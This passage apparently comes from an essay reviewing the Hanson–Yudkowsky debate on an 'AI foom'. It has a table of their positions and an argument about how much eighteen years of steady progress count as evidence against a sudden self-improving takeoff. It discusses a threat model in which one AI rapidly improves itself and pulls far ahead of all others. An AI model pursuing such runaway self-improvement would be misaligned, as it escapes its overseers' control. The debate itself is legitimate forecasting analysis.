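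| Do improvements spread between projects? | No, they stay local ("Permitted Possibilities and Locality") | Yes ("Shared AI Wins") | Laboratories use similar designs and stay months apart | For Hanson on human research; open for AIs that rewrite themselves |
| Does AI depend mostly on algorithms? | Yes ("Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", 2013) | No, also on content and cheaper hardware (summary of the 2011 debate) | Computing power and better methods have contributed similar amounts | For Hanson on how people built AI; open for the best possible design |
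| Is content more important than architecture? | No (2011 debate) | Yes (2011 debate) | Simple designs trained on vast amounts of human writing | No, it depends on the definitions |
| Will one AI pull far ahead within weeks or less? | Likely at some point ("Recursive Self-Improvement") | Less than 1% for a sudden rise of hand-coded AI ("Setting the Stage") | It hasn't happened | No, untested |

### Why the quiet years count for little

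Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after an AI becomes good enough at improving itself. Before that point he expected much the same as Hanson, so eighteen years of ordinary progress without a foom are only weak evidence about which of them is right. Similarly, every chain reaction in Fermi's pile died out until his team had added more than 56 layers. The last row is therefore not a clear win for Hanson.

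How much the absence of a foom so far should count against Yudkowsky's view depends on how likely that view made one by now. If it implied a 10% chance of a foom by 2026, and Hanson's view implied almost none, someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2008 should now give Yudkowsky's about 47%. If Yudkowsky's view implied a 90% chance instead, they should give it about 9%. He didn't commit to either figure, and said of the arrival of machine intelligence, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either".

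The past eighteen years are evidence against Yudkowsky's account of how AI would reach the threshold, in which a few programmers in a basement find the last insights while AI still hardly matters to anyone else. Large companies have instead spent enormous sums on AI and sold their weaker systems along the way. But someone could reject the basement scenario and still expect a threshold.

The same reasoning limits how much credit Hanson can claim. Someone who thought in 2008 that a foom was as likely as not, but decades away, would have been no more surprised by the years since than Hanson was. Another ten years of steady progress with AI doing most of the research would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky than the period since 2008, because he expected a foom to start at about that stage or earlier.
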